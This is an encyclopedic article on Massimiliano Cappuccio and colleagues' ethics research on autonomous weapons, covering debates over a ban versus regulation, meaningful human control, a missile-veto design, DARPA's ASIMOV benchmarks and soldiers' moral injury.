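# Massimiliano Cappuccio on the ethics of autonomous weapons and military AI

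## Cappuccio, his research group and the dispute over autonomous weapons

Massimiliano (Max) Cappuccio is a philosopher of cognition and technology at UNSW Canberra, the University of New South Wales campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Since about 2020 he has written, mostly with colleagues, on the ethics of autonomous weapons and military artificial intelligence (AI). He and his co-authors argue that states should regulate such weapons instead of banning them, and that human control over a weapon begins long before anyone fires it. They also want armed forces to consider how these machines affect soldiers' character.

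Cappuccio came to military ethics from embodied cognition, the study of how thinking depends on the body and its surroundings as well as on the brain. According to UNSW's *Dr Max Cappuccio*, he studied in Milan, wrote a prize-winning master's thesis on Alan Turing and took a doctorate at Pavia in 2008 on empathy and mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. Much of his work in embodied cognition examined how athletes control their movements without thinking about them, and why they "choke", failing under pressure at things they can normally do. In 2019 he edited the MIT Press *Handbook of Embodied Cognition and Sport Psychology*. He also worked on social robots, machines built to interact with people, including systems that measure how well autistic children pay attention during sessions with a robot.

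Two topics in this early work bear on weapons. One is the frame problem, a machine's difficulty in telling which features of an open-ended situation matter to its decision. Cappuccio gave a conference paper in 2016 on its implications for ethical decisions by artificial agents. The other is virtue ethics, which judges acts and institutions by the character they express and form. In assessing a new weapon, a consequentialist weighs harms and benefits, a deontologist looks for a breached duty or right, and a virtue ethicist asks how using it would shape the character of soldiers and the army. This last question suits a philosopher of skill because, on this view, people acquire courage and good judgement by practice and can lose them without it. In *A Taste of Armageddon* (2022), Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar accordingly treat moral injury, the lasting harm of having done or witnessed something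 one believes deeply wrong, as a deterioration of character.

### What the dispute is about

Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt (2022), in *Taming the Killer Robot*, define an autonomous weapon system (AWS) as a machine designed to search for, select and engage (attack) targets independently. The definition depends on who controls these critical functions, so a missile that a soldier aims at a particular tank is not an AWS, however advanced its steering. Automated gun turrets that fire at anything nearby come much closer to meeting the definition. Computerworld's *Killer robot campaign defector to 'embed ethics' in autonomous weapons* reported in 2019 that several forces, including the Australian Navy, had used such turrets for years. Most definitions agree on this much, but Galliott and his co-authors point out that they differ on the technical details a treaty would need.

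The same article describes a tank whose cameras pick out a "person with weapon" and whose gun then turns towards the target. If the gun cannot fire until a soldier approves the shot, the soldier is *in the loop*. If it will fire by itself but a soldier watches and can stop it, the soldier is *on the loop*. If nobody is watching, the human is *out of the loop*. These terms don't specify how much the person understands or can change. A soldier who approves every suggestion on the screen, a habit psychologists call automation bias, has very little control despite being in the loop.

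Jai Galliott, Cappuccio's most frequent co-author on defence, uses the phrase "human in the loop" more loosely. He told Computerworld that there would always be a human somewhere in the loop, that the only issue was where and how far from the effect, and that programmers bear part of the responsibility for what the weapon does. This is a fair point about responsibility, but in this broad sense every weapon ever made has a human in the loop, so the phrase no longer distinguishes one kind of weapon from another.

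The term *meaningful human control* is meant to capture what the loop terms leave out, which is that people must understand and influence a weapon's use of force enough to answer for it. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW, led 122 AI experts working in Australia in asking the prime minister to oppose weapons that select targets and use lethal force without such control. The dispute is mainly over what counts as meaningful. Some hold that a person must judge each attack, or at least be able to halt it. Others, including Cappuccio and his co-authors, think it can be enough that people design, test and limit the weapon and remain accountable for deploying it. The US Department of Defense has its own, vaguer standard, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

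There are three broad answers to what states should do about autonomous weapons, the first of which is to ban them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty like those on chemical weapons and cluster munitions. In UNSW's *Should we ban killer robots* (2022), the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker sorts the arguments for a ban into two kinds: that the machines will kill indiscriminately or disproportionately, and that letting a machine choose to kill a human being is wrong whatever the results. Walsh adds that the weapons will reach the black market once states build them, and that they would carry out any order, including an order to kill every child.

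The second answer is regulation, which Cappuccio supports. He, Galliott and Wyatt call for international legal and ethical standards covering the design, development and deployment of each system, and predict that a ban would encourage secret programmes. The third answer is to rely on existing law, since the law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate attacks and excessive harm to civilians, whatever the weapon. Australia's Department of Defence has placed its policy within that law, and Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* records its commitment to use AI responsibly and "consistent with our international legal obligations". These two answers overlap a good deal because most proposals for regulation take their content from the law of armed conflict.

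Baker observes that less developed states tend to favour a ban, while technologically advanced ones are less supportive. Most Australians disagreed with the regulators, at least in December 2018, when an Ipsos poll found that 59 per cent opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 15 per cent supported it.

### The group and its members

Cappuccio is deputy director of the Values in Defence and Security Technology group at UNSW Canberra. The group uses value-sensitive design, which means building the values of users and society into a technology from the first design stage instead of judging the finished product. UNSW's *Shaping technology around the human experience* lists the group's interests as lethal autonomous weapons, drones, AI, big data, blockchain, the enhancement of soldiers, and space and quantum computing.

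Galliott, a former Royal Australian Navy officer, shaped the group. He already led it when he was a fellow at West Point in 2018–19, according to the Modern War Institute's *Jai Galliott*, and the Australian Army Research Centre's *Jai Galliott* describes him as its director in a biography that includes his 2021 books. His *Military Robots: Mapping the Moral Landscape* came out about five years before Cappuccio's first defence papers. In 2019 he and Jason Scholz proposed "minimally just AI", a weapon in which software may cancel an attack but does not choose targets. By July 2022 both Galliott and Austin Wyatt, the third author of *Taming the Killer Robot*, worked for the Defence Science and Technology Group, part of the Australian Department of Defence. The group's page also lists a 2018 article on autonomous weapons and human control that Tim McFarland wrote for the Red Cross's law blog.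 McFarland published a chapter with Galliott and Cappuccio in 2020.

The group probably no longer functions as one. An earlier UNSW brochure, *Value-Sensitive Design*, advertised an international team of ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, cognitive scientists and engineers, many with security clearances. In September 2026 the group's page listed two researchers, Cappuccio and Keith Joiner, a senior lecturer in aircraft systems testing. Two months later, Cappuccio's profile still listed him as deputy director. He continues to publish on defence, but he is the sole author of his 2025 and 2026 journal articles on the subject.

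### Who paid

Much of the money came from defence departments. The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research supported *A Taste of Armageddon*. The brochure lists the Australian and US Departments of Defence as the group's partners and mentions a $1 million study of the ethical and legal side of American drone development. The largest sum was for a five-year, $9 million study of ethical constraints on autonomous systems, which Galliott and Rain Liivoja of the University of Queensland began in 2019. It was financed through Australia's Defence Cooperative Research Centre for Trusted Autonomous Systems, with $3.5 million from their two universities.

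Critics objected at once. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch called the effort "doomed" because it was based on the assumption that engineers can program ethics and the laws of war into machines. Walsh said his own university had "severely disappointed" him.

None of this makes the arguments wrong. Galliott once signed an open letter for a ban and dates his change of mind to 2015, four years before the large grant, which counts against the suspicion that the grant bought his opinion. Nor do all the papers favour the funder. *A Taste of Armageddon* asks whether armies should replace soldiers with machines to spare them moral injury, and finds that doing so could erode military virtue in another way. The money probably has more influence by determining whose work gets funded. A defence department has every reason to fund people who think autonomous weapons can be made acceptable, and little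 reason to fund people who want them prohibited, so many papers from one funded group are weaker evidence than the same number from scholars with no common funder.

The group's advertising gives more cause for caution than the grants do. In the same line, the group promises clients better alignment with social values and "limiting negative PR". It also cites experience in "positively managing" media coverage, and calls its design method "proven" to give better results without naming a supporting study. These consultant's promises matter most where the papers rely on factual claims that suit the client, such as the claim in *Taming the Killer Robot* that democratic armed forces test new weapons at least as stringently as civilian industry tests its products.

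### Baker's book and the DARPA project

Accounts of UNSW's work on autonomous weapons often mention Baker alongside Cappuccio, but he works in a different part of the university. UNSW's *Professor Deane Baker* lists him in the School of Humanities and Social Sciences and as director of the Military Ethics Research Lab and Innovation Network, a separate group. His connection with Cappuccio's circle is intellectual, through a chapter he wrote for *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the 2021 collection that Galliott edited with Duncan MacIntosh and Jens David Ohlin.

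That chapter, "The robot dogs of war", shares its central image with Baker's short book *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022). Baker sets science fiction aside and compares autonomous weapons with two older kinds of fighter that commanders never fully controlled, mercenaries and weaponised animals. He groups the objections under trust and reliability, control and accountability, and motives and dignity, and concludes that each is serious but that even together they do not justify a ban. The comparison is useful against the view that imperfect control is new in war. It is less useful on scale and accountability, because a war dog cannot be copied ten thousand times overnight and a machine cannot stand trial as a mercenary can.

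Baker also leads UNSW's part in ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), a programme meant to measure what the philosophers argue about. DARPA (2024), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced seven contractors for it in December 2024. They are meant to find numerical benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to act in it. The programme builds no weapons. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, the programme lasts 24 months and has two phases.

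UNSW's project is called Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems. Baker's team draws on computing researchers in Canberra, lawyers in Sydney and a centre for human–robot teamwork at Arizona State University (UNSW, 2025). Cappuccio's name does not appear in the announcement, and his publication list includes nothing from the project.

*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), by the UNSW Canberra engineers Akay, Tolley and Abbass, is the most likely product of the project so far. The link is an inference, because the engineers acknowledge a US Department of Defense subcontract to UNSW without naming DARPA, whereas DARPA lists UNSW as a contractor in its own right.

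The problem they address is real. A simulator can put a weapon through thousands of situations, and each one requires weighing, for example, the protection of one's own troops against proportionality (the limit on civilian harm relative to military gain). No commander can review them all. So people approve the measures beforehand, the software sets their weights based on how much each measure varies across the simulated runs, and people then choose among the final options.

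Akay and colleagues invent an example in which one formula weights troop protection at 0.54 and proportionality at 0.46, and the weapon looks better suited to the first of two scenarios, by 9.94 to 8.92. A second formula, which includes an expert's prior expectations, raises the weight on proportionality to 0.93, and the weapon then looks better suited to the second scenario, by 9.86 to 4.77. They take this to show the importance of human judgement. The example also shows how much the result depends on the choice of formula. Variation is an odd basis for moral weight, because by their reasoning casualties that stay high in every scenario should count for less. The first formula also contradicts its stated rationale, since it gives the most weight to a measure whose variance is the same for every option, and they wanted to give such measures the least.

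Kitware, another ASIMOV contractor, has taken part in a fuller attempt. In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) break the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, governable) down into 135 observable behaviours, which they use to score a simulated drone that searches for objects such as a mobile radar and reports them. Each behaviour has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and the score for a run is the lowest difficulty among the behaviours the drone got right. A separate confidence figure reflects how many it got right. The results can look odd. In their worked example, the drone fails an easy task on its second run, and its score rises from 30 to 50 while confidence falls from 100 to 66 per cent.

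A deeper problem is that the sample table rates "ethical difficulty" by time of day, rain, fog and altitude, although the framework can also vary the number of bystanders. The example of the hardest kind of case is finding an object in clutter on a rainy day. A drone that manages this has shown that it sees well, but not that it would recognise a man trying to surrender. Recognising surrender is closer to the frame problem that Cappuccio raised in 2016.

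### His papers on defence

Galliott is first author of the paper against a ban, while Cappuccio leads the work on soldiers' character and on teams of soldiers and robots. The dates below are those of the journal issue, although several articles appeared online a year earlier.

| Year | Authors, in order | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | McFarland, Galliott, Cappuccio | *The Big Data Paradox and Its Importance to Strategy and Military Systems Development* | Data in military planning |
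| 2021 | Cappuccio, Galliott, Sandoval | *Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams* | Seeing human traits in military robots |
| 2022 | Cappuccio, Galliott, Sandoval | *Saving Private Robot* | The same, in teams of soldiers and machines |
| 2022 | Cappuccio, Galliott, Alnajjar | *A Taste of Armageddon* | Moral injury and the loss of moral skill |
| 2022 | Galliott, Cappuccio, Wyatt | *Taming the Killer Robot* | Eleven principles in place of a ban |
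| 2024 | Cappuccio, Galliott, Eyssel, Lanteri | *Autonomous Systems and Technology Resistance* | Trust, acceptance and tolerance |
| 2025 | Cappuccio | *The invisible (yet real) wounds of character* | Moral injury |
| 2026 | Cappuccio | *East Asian Attitudes Towards Defence Autonomous Technologies* | Cultural attitudes |

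## Regulation instead of a ban, and where human control should lie

Galliott and colleagues spend the first half of *Taming the Killer Robot* arguing against a ban on AWS and the second half proposing eleven principles for armed forces to adopt instead.

### How the argument against a ban works

They criticize an open letter that founders of AI and robotics companies sent in 2017 to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss AWS. They see two worries behind the letter. The first is that commanders who leave tactical decisions to machines will lose moral skill, stop noticing the harm war does to people and blame the machines for their own mistakes. The second is that AI will never reliably tell fighters from civilians or keep harm proportionate.

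Galliott and colleagues call both worries reasonable but deny that either leads to a ban. Imperfect technology can't be the real reason for one, they argue, since nobody demands an unconditional ban on self-driving cars. The difficulty of writing suitable rules can't be the reason either, since the letter never says that such rules are impossible. That leaves the belief that armed forces are unable or unwilling to set and enforce ethical limits. A ban follows only if this belief is true now and will stay true, and Galliott and colleagues think it is false. Democratic armies test new weapons thoroughly, they say, and military and moral aims often coincide, because a more selective weapon helps the commander and spares bystanders.

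The argument by elimination overlooks that someone could trust the Australian Army completely and still share the letter's fears. The letter warns of despots and terrorists using these weapons, hackers taking them over, and wars too fast for people to follow. Cappuccio and his co-authors add to the worry by noting that terrorist groups can already afford the cheapest and least safe models. They could reply that terrorists ignore treaties, which is true, but terrorists ignore ethical principles too. A ban might at least reduce the number of factories from which such groups can buy or steal.

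### Four flaws and three conditions

The authors see four flaws in a ban. The first is ethical, since a ban would delay weapons that could make war less cruel. They go further than many defenders of AWS and say that using one is sometimes a duty. They rely for this claim on a footnote of invented cases from the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, including one in which a village activates a robot to kill invaders who would inflict great indignity on the villagers. The villagers may well be right to do so, but poison gas might also save a village, and states still banned it because of what happens when every army has it.

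The scientific flaw is that a ban would stop researchers from collecting data that could show whether autonomous systems, including civilian ones, deserve trust. This objection applies to a ban on research, but a weapons treaty need not ban research. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, allows research on protection against gas.

Their political objection is stronger. AWS have much in common with civilian machines, which makes them harder to single out than landmines or blinding lasers. A state could evade a ban by writing autonomous software for a vehicle that normally has a crew, and inspectors would need deep technical access to notice. The authors also say that the dispute over a ban delays rules that states need now, such as rules to keep two countries' autonomous weapons from starting an escalation that neither side wanted. The fourth flaw, in governance, is that a ban would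 discourage the developers who have the most reason to drop an unsafe design, leaving the work to the suppliers of militias.

These last two are predictions, and the claim about delay fits the record poorly. The Pentagon adopted its five AI principles in February 2020, almost seven years after the ban campaign launched. A few months earlier, the states in the CCW talks had agreed on eleven guiding principles. Both sets are vague and non-binding, but the campaign did not prevent them.

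Galliott and colleagues set three conditions for the justified use of AWS instead of giving a single verdict on all of them. The weapon's designers must have sound moral aims, such as reducing civilian casualties. The technology must be mature enough to achieve those aims. And each decision to deploy must respect the rules of engagement and just war theory, the traditional account of when and how it is right to fight. Separating the conditions is useful because a gun that shoots down incoming missiles could meet all three, while a drone that hunts people in a city fails the second. Galliott and colleagues accuse the ban's supporters of conflating the conditions by assuming that an army in a hurry to make the technology work will neglect the other two. They don't say who decides whether a weapon meets the conditions, and if it is the state that wants to use the weapon, the distrust they set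 out to dispel returns.

### The eleven principles

Several of the principles concern permission. A weapon should be acceptable to the society it defends, comply with national law, and work with allies' systems under shared rules. The authors expect a close bloc such as the Five Eyes intelligence alliance to adopt the full set of principles first. Two more principles concern accountability. People must be able to justify and explain decisions, including the machine's, and the weapon must operate within a system of human control.

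The largest group of principles is for engineers, who should look for moral problems at the design stage, obtain safety certification (preferably under an international body such as the UN), check training data for bias, and plan for breakdowns. The example given for the last of these is a South African anti-aircraft gun that malfunctioned during a 2007 exercise and killed nine soldiers. A weapon that fails safely might disconnect its own firing unit, shut itself down, or send rescue devices to people it has left stranded at sea. Of the two remaining principles, one says that soldiers who work with the machines should be able to flourish, and the other protects the environment and cultural sites.

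Most of this is hard to object to, and much of it would apply equally to ordinary military equipment, such as a truck. Explainability is more demanding. It requires an AI's decisions to come from processes that the people overseeing it can scrutinise and understand. Taken literally, that rules out many of the neural networks that weapons rely on to recognise objects. Yet the next principle treats the "black box" problem as a calculated risk that makers and users knowingly accept. It is therefore unclear to an engineer whether an opaque but accurate vision system is allowed, because the first principle suggests it isn't and the second suggests it is.

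### Control without anyone watching

Cappuccio and his co-authors argue that people must be able to exert "at least an indirect, asynchronous influence" over an AWS's decisions. The influence is indirect because it can work through code, training data and doctrine, and asynchronous because people can exert it well before the attack. A weapon operating without oversight must have a record of reliability, behave in ways people can understand and predict, and have a log of human input. Accountability then extends from programmers through training officers and quality-assurance staff to the commander, "without necessarily calling for a human to be in or on the loop" at the moment of killing.

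The word "necessarily" leaves room for live supervision, which the authors count on in places. They praise AI weapons because legitimate leaders could change the settings seconds before impact, and they list remote shutdown among the remedies for malfunction. Both require someone to be in contact with the weapon. But the authors defend only a minimum standard of human control, which a weapon can meet without anyone watching it.

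Stricter interpretations of meaningful human control rule out such a weapon. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, a leading campaigner for a ban, ranks control on five levels. At the highest, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At lower levels, a person approves the machine's choice or has a short time to veto it, and at the lowest the machine selects and attacks targets alone. Sharkey rejects even a person merely approving the machine's choice, because of automation bias. Galliott and colleagues cite his chapter in the note to their sentence about the loop, but they permit the level he ranks lowest.

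The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, has taken a middle position. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. It would limit the rest by type of target, area and duration, and require that a human be able to intervene. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

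The difference matters when time passes between launch and attack. Suppose a unit launches a drone on Monday to attack armoured vehicles in a valley, and by Thursday refugees are sheltering beside an abandoned tank. The ICRC wants limits on time and place so that what the unit knew at launch is still true when the drone fires. Under the minimum that Galliott and colleagues set, Monday's decisions can count as control as long as people can reconstruct them and answer for them. A careful commander would set a short time limit, and the law may well require one, but then it is the limit that protects the refugees, and the asynchronous influence adds little protection.

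### A missile that cancels an order

Cappuccio and his co-authors offer minimally just AI (MinAI) as a model. The design comes from Galliott and Scholz's article *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018), which later papers date to 2019. Suppose a commander orders a missile strike on a warehouse that intelligence lists as an ammunition store. A medical team has since moved in and hung out a Red Cross flag. As the missile approaches, its camera detects the flag, which was not in the targeting data. The missile then does not carry out the order, but follows a pre-set failsafe and logs the event for later review.

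This would prevent strikes based on old or wrong information, which happen in real wars. If the software misses the flag, the missile does what an ordinary missile would have done, so the design can hardly make things worse, unless commanders who rely on it begin to check their targets less carefully.

An autonomous weapon could fail to recognize a protective sign such as a Red Cross flag. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers put patches on stop signs to look like wear and tear, and a neural network read every sign as a 45-mph speed sign. They side with a second team, who found that detectors, which must first locate the sign in a whole scene, were never fooled. But in 2018 Shang-Tse Chen and colleagues printed stop signs that fooled a detector of the type the second team had used. None of these experiments tested whether a Red Cross flag could be recognized from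 a missile.

Faked signs are harder to deal with. A fighter who paints a red cross on an arms depot commits perfidy, a war crime, but the missile still turns away. Galliott and Scholz answer that the Red Cross can help to expose false sites, and that the weapon reacts only to *unexpected* signs. Once planners have judged a sign to be fake, they can set the weapon to ignore it, and the strike goes ahead. But if they wrongly judge a real hospital to be a fake, it loses its protection, and the veto fails in a case where people most need it.

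MinAI does not improve the original choice of target. Most civilians display no protected sign, so the software does not protect a family in an unmarked house unless someone makes a recognised gesture of surrender. Galliott and Scholz also deliberately leave out any assessment of proportionality. They contrast MinAI with the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a program meant to check each proposed attack against the laws of war, and argue that such complex reasoning could introduce fatal errors. In 2018 they wrote that neural networks could not match human judgement in open settings such as roads and conflict zones, though driverless taxis have since weakened the claim about roads.

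MinAI is a good idea, but it does little for the case against a ban. Galliott and colleagues call it an AWS architecture, yet by their own definition an AWS selects its targets, and this weapon doesn't, so a treaty against AWS would leave it legal. Galliott and Scholz avoid this conclusion by reading the campaign for a ban as hostile to all AI in weapons, citing Toby Walsh's 2017 letter to Australia's prime minister. But that letter opposed only weapons without meaningful human control. Its signatories could welcome a missile that carries out a human's decision and sometimes aborts the attack.

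### Objections that do not depend on distrust

Some philosophers would object to AWS even if every army were honest and competent. Robert Sparrow bases his objection on responsibility in his 2007 article "Killer Robots". If a weapon learns and makes its own choices, its programmers cannot foresee what it will do, and its commander cannot control it. The machine cannot be meaningfully punished. So when it kills the wrong people, nobody can fairly be held responsible, and Sparrow thinks that fighting a just war requires that somebody can be.

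Galliott and colleagues have a decent answer to part of this. They agree that a machine cannot bear blame, but argue that when its opacity is a known risk, the people who accept that risk are responsible, much as a driver who knows the brakes are worn is responsible for driving the car. They also warn that without explicit standards for designers, the "problem of many hands", where blame is hard to divide, could become a problem of "no hands", where nobody is held responsible.

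The brakes comparison works for recklessness, but less well when the designers met the standard, the certifiers tested the weapon, the commander followed the manual, and the weapon still killed a family. The authors say only that commanders and developers are accountable "to some extent". They could add that ordinary weapons also cause deaths for which nobody is to blame, but Sparrow's more specific worry is that no person made the decision to attack the people an autonomous weapon kills.

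In a 2012 article for the ICRC's journal, Peter Asaro argues that a lawful killing requires a human being to consider whether that killing is justified, and that states have a duty not to hand this judgement over to an automated process, however accurate. The authors list his article among the sources of the ban movement but never address this argument. Their nearest reply is in the footnote about the village, where they quote MacIntosh to the effect that rightful killing need only be "under the control of morality". One of MacIntosh's other cases concerns the dignity of an executioner whom the killing would degrade, rather than the dignity of the person killed.

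*Taming the Killer Robot* could have found better support in Amanda Sharkey, a critic of AWS. In a 2019 article on autonomous weapons and human dignity, she accepts that AWS can violate dignity but concludes that other weapons do too. For this reason, and because dignity has several meanings, she advises opponents of AWS not to rely on it alone. Her point weakens dignity as a reason to single out AWS, but it doesn't answer Asaro's argument, because an artillery crew that shells a position has at least decided to shell it. *Taming the Killer Robot* doesn't answer his argument either, so its claim that distrust of armies is the real motive for a ban fails.

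### Does vagueness hurt only the ban?

Galliott and colleagues argue that without an agreed definition of AWS, a ban would cover either every autonomous technology or none. Regulation has an advantage because a duty to test for bias or plan for malfunctions can apply to all military AI. Under a ban, the definition determines what is prohibited, so states have a strong motive to dispute it and design around it. But any rule meant only for weapons that select their own targets needs the same definition as a ban. Inspection might even be harder under regulation, because outsiders would have to see a weapon's code and training data to check whether the weapon is explainable or the data are sound.

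The authors take several of their points about the ban campaign, including the one about crewed vehicles with autonomous software, from the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer. Rosert and Sauer support a ban themselves and object only to how it has been framed. In 2019 they published an article called "Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First". Their 2021 article, "How (not) to stop the killer robots", criticises the campaign's strategy in order to improve it. They think campaigners copied the methods that worked against landmines and should concentrate on human control instead of on a category of weapon.

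Galliott and colleagues also discuss the weaknesses of their proposal. They answer the charge that the principles are vague by saying that principles are meant to be general and need guidelines for particular situations. They would use just war theory and the law of armed conflict to settle conflicts between principles, such as when soldiers' welfare uses up natural resources. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely mostly on documents that nobody has written yet.

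The reply on enforcement is weaker. The authors admit that it is often unclear who could legitimately enforce the principles, and propose a group of independent experts. Such groups usually work in secret and publish heavily redacted reports, but the authors think they can still be effective. They cite the collapse of Google's AI ethics board as proof that experts can influence a giant company, if only through public backlash. By their account, the board lasted just over a week and collapsed over its membership. It never had time to audit anything, and a panel can't count on public backlash if its findings stay classified.

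### Where the talks and Australian policy stand

If the demand for a ban were blocking regulation, states that oppose a ban should be willing to regulate. The UN talks of 2025 and 2026 offer a rough test of this. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The resolution calls on the CCW talks to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, which reports the earlier committee vote.

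The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The plan under consideration at its November 2026 review conference in Geneva is to hold fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and produce a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Halfway through the conference, the ban campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

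Magnus Løvold, who clearly favors a treaty, describes the last night of the UN talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Treaty supporters gave up one phrase after another, and at about two in the morning they proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and it leaves the instrument's legal status open. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the 128 participating states have two years to draft it. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), saw no firm commitment to rein in the weapons.

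This complicates the political argument in *Taming the Killer Robot*. Russia rejected "restrictions", which are a form of regulation, along with prohibitions, even though the other side had already stopped insisting on a binding treaty. The Geneva draft also combined a ban with regulation, much as the ICRC recommends, whereas the 2022 article is organised around a choice between them.

Australia's published policy is close to the article's view of control. In a 2019 paper for the CCW talks, the government described a "system of control" with many layers, from design, testing and legal review to training, rules of engagement and targeting. Galliott and colleagues likewise say that AWS operate within a system of the law of armed conflict, targeting doctrine and weapons reviews. The Australian Department of Defence cleared their article for release, though the views in it are their own. In 2023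 Australia joined the United States and several other allies in proposing draft articles that would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the existing law of armed conflict and regulate the others under that law. The Geneva mandate does not oblige Australia to go further.

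## What autonomous weapons do to soldiers' character

One of the eleven principles is that soldiers who work with AWS should be able to flourish. AWS could help by sparing soldiers the act of killing. In *A Taste of Armageddon*, Cappuccio and colleagues consider whether armies must therefore replace soldiers with machines. They ask whether AWS can reduce the risk of moral injury more effectively than similar remedies, and whether this remedy would be ethically acceptable. They weigh moral injury against the opposite risk, moral deskilling, in which soldiers lose moral judgement because machines make the decisions that used to exercise it. They conclude that using AWS in this way involves "problematic trade-offs" for military virtue.

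The article shares its title with a 1967 episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets have fought a war by computer for five centuries. Citizens the computer counts as dead walk into disintegration chambers. The cities stay intact, and nobody feels much need to make peace.

### Moral injury as damage to character

Moral injury overlaps with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and a soldier can have both. But PTSD typically follows danger and fear, while moral injury involves guilt, shame or a sense of betrayal. Griffin and colleagues surveyed 1,232 American veterans, healthcare workers and first responders in a study that appears in ARQ's *Moral Injury* (2025), a Dutch library's bulletin of new research. Six per cent screened positive for probable moral injury. Those who did had about six times the odds of ever having attempted suicide compared with the others, even after the researchers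 accounted for other mental health problems.

Cappuccio and colleagues see moral injury as a deterioration of character, "a disgrace that just societies and institutions are morally committed to preventing". If it were only a medical condition, an army could treat autonomous weapons as protective equipment, like a better helmet. Seeing it as a matter of character makes the duty to prevent it weightier, but also limits the means. Soldiers who no longer care whom their army kills are unlikely to suffer moral injury and could appear very healthy in a survey, but a virtue ethicist would still think an army of such soldiers was in a terrible state.

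Cappuccio had already reasoned this way about robots in "Sympathy for Dolores" (2019), a paper written with Anco Peeters and William McDonald and named after an android in the television series *Westworld*. They argue that robots have no rights but still deserve some moral consideration, because people cultivate virtues and vices in how they treat them. Someone who enjoys tormenting a lifelike robot may be practising cruelty, even if the robot feels nothing. The article on weapons applies the same concern to soldiers who hand over a task to a machine.

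The character view does not easily fit some cases. A Swedish veteran recalled a badly wounded civilian woman whom the camp hospital refused to take in by helicopter. Being haunted by that refusal does not obviously make someone a worse person, since a decent person would be haunted by it. The word "disgrace" fits the institution better than the veteran. It makes more sense to speak of deterioration if a soldier later turns cynical or stops trusting his own judgement.

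Other accounts define moral injury differently. In *Understanding moral injury from a character domain perspective*, Atuel and colleagues distinguish its clinical side from its character side. The character side begins when someone fails to live up to a virtue that their group prescribes, and suffering or death results. This describes a soldier who shot a prisoner, but not the Swedish veteran. In *Moral Injury, Moral Identity and Warfighting*, Miller rejects the idea that moral injury requires wrongdoing or betrayal. He describes it as damage to a person's moral identity, which he defines as caring deeply about things worth caring about, such as other people's lives. On this account, the veteran can be injured without having failed at anything, which seems right.

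Cappuccio returned to the subject alone in "The invisible (yet real) wounds of character" (2025). According to ARQ, the article adds the disruption of practical wisdom to the deterioration of character. Practical wisdom is the ability to see what a situation calls for and act on it. The article moves towards an enactivist account, which treats the mind as something a living creature does in dealing with its surroundings, rather than as a processor in the head that builds a picture of the world. If practical wisdom works like this, an injured soldier may still know every rule but have lost the feel for applying them, and see only threats in a crowd he once read easily. The loss would resemble the "choking" that Cappuccio studied in athletes. This account would also suggest that recovery takes practice among other people, and that talking about the past may not be enough.

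### Would the machines prevent it?

Autonomous weapons can prevent only those moral injuries that come from tasks they take over from soldiers. Killing is one cause of distress. In 2010 Shira Maguen and colleagues reported that, among 2,797 American soldiers back from Iraq, those who had killed had more PTSD symptoms, even after allowing for how much combat they had seen. But many morally injurious events involve no killing by the soldier.

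*Risk Factors for Moral Injury Among Canadian Armed Forces Personnel* uses a 2018 survey of 2,941 serving members and veterans. Among stressful experiences on deployment, the strongest predictors of moral injury were feeling responsible for an ally's death and being unable to respond in a threatening situation. Military sexual trauma also predicted it, including among people who had never deployed. Sending machines in place of soldiers might prevent some of the deaths for which comrades blame themselves. It would do nothing about sexual assault, and it could leave more soldiers watching events they cannot influence.

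The Swedish veteran's story comes from *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, in which 504 veterans, about a quarter of the sample, reported a morally challenging situation on deployment. Several described being forbidden to help. Ambulances could not enter a bombed city, and commanders held back a unit that was ready to rescue a police post under attack. Only eight of the 504 scored above the cutoff for moral injury. Swedish deployments may have involved little killing, so the low number does not make moral injury unimportant, but it is a reason not to assume that most soldiers who face a terrible choice come home morally injured.

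Drone crews seem to offer a more direct test because they kill from a distance and often in complete safety. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review of research on PTSD, reports that operators suffer from the disorder about as often as some combat troops. It cites a large study by Nelson and colleagues that found an incidence of 8.2 per cent within 24 months among US Army operators. The review adds that operators often suffer moral injury from the ethical complexity of remote killing and from knowing about collateral damage.

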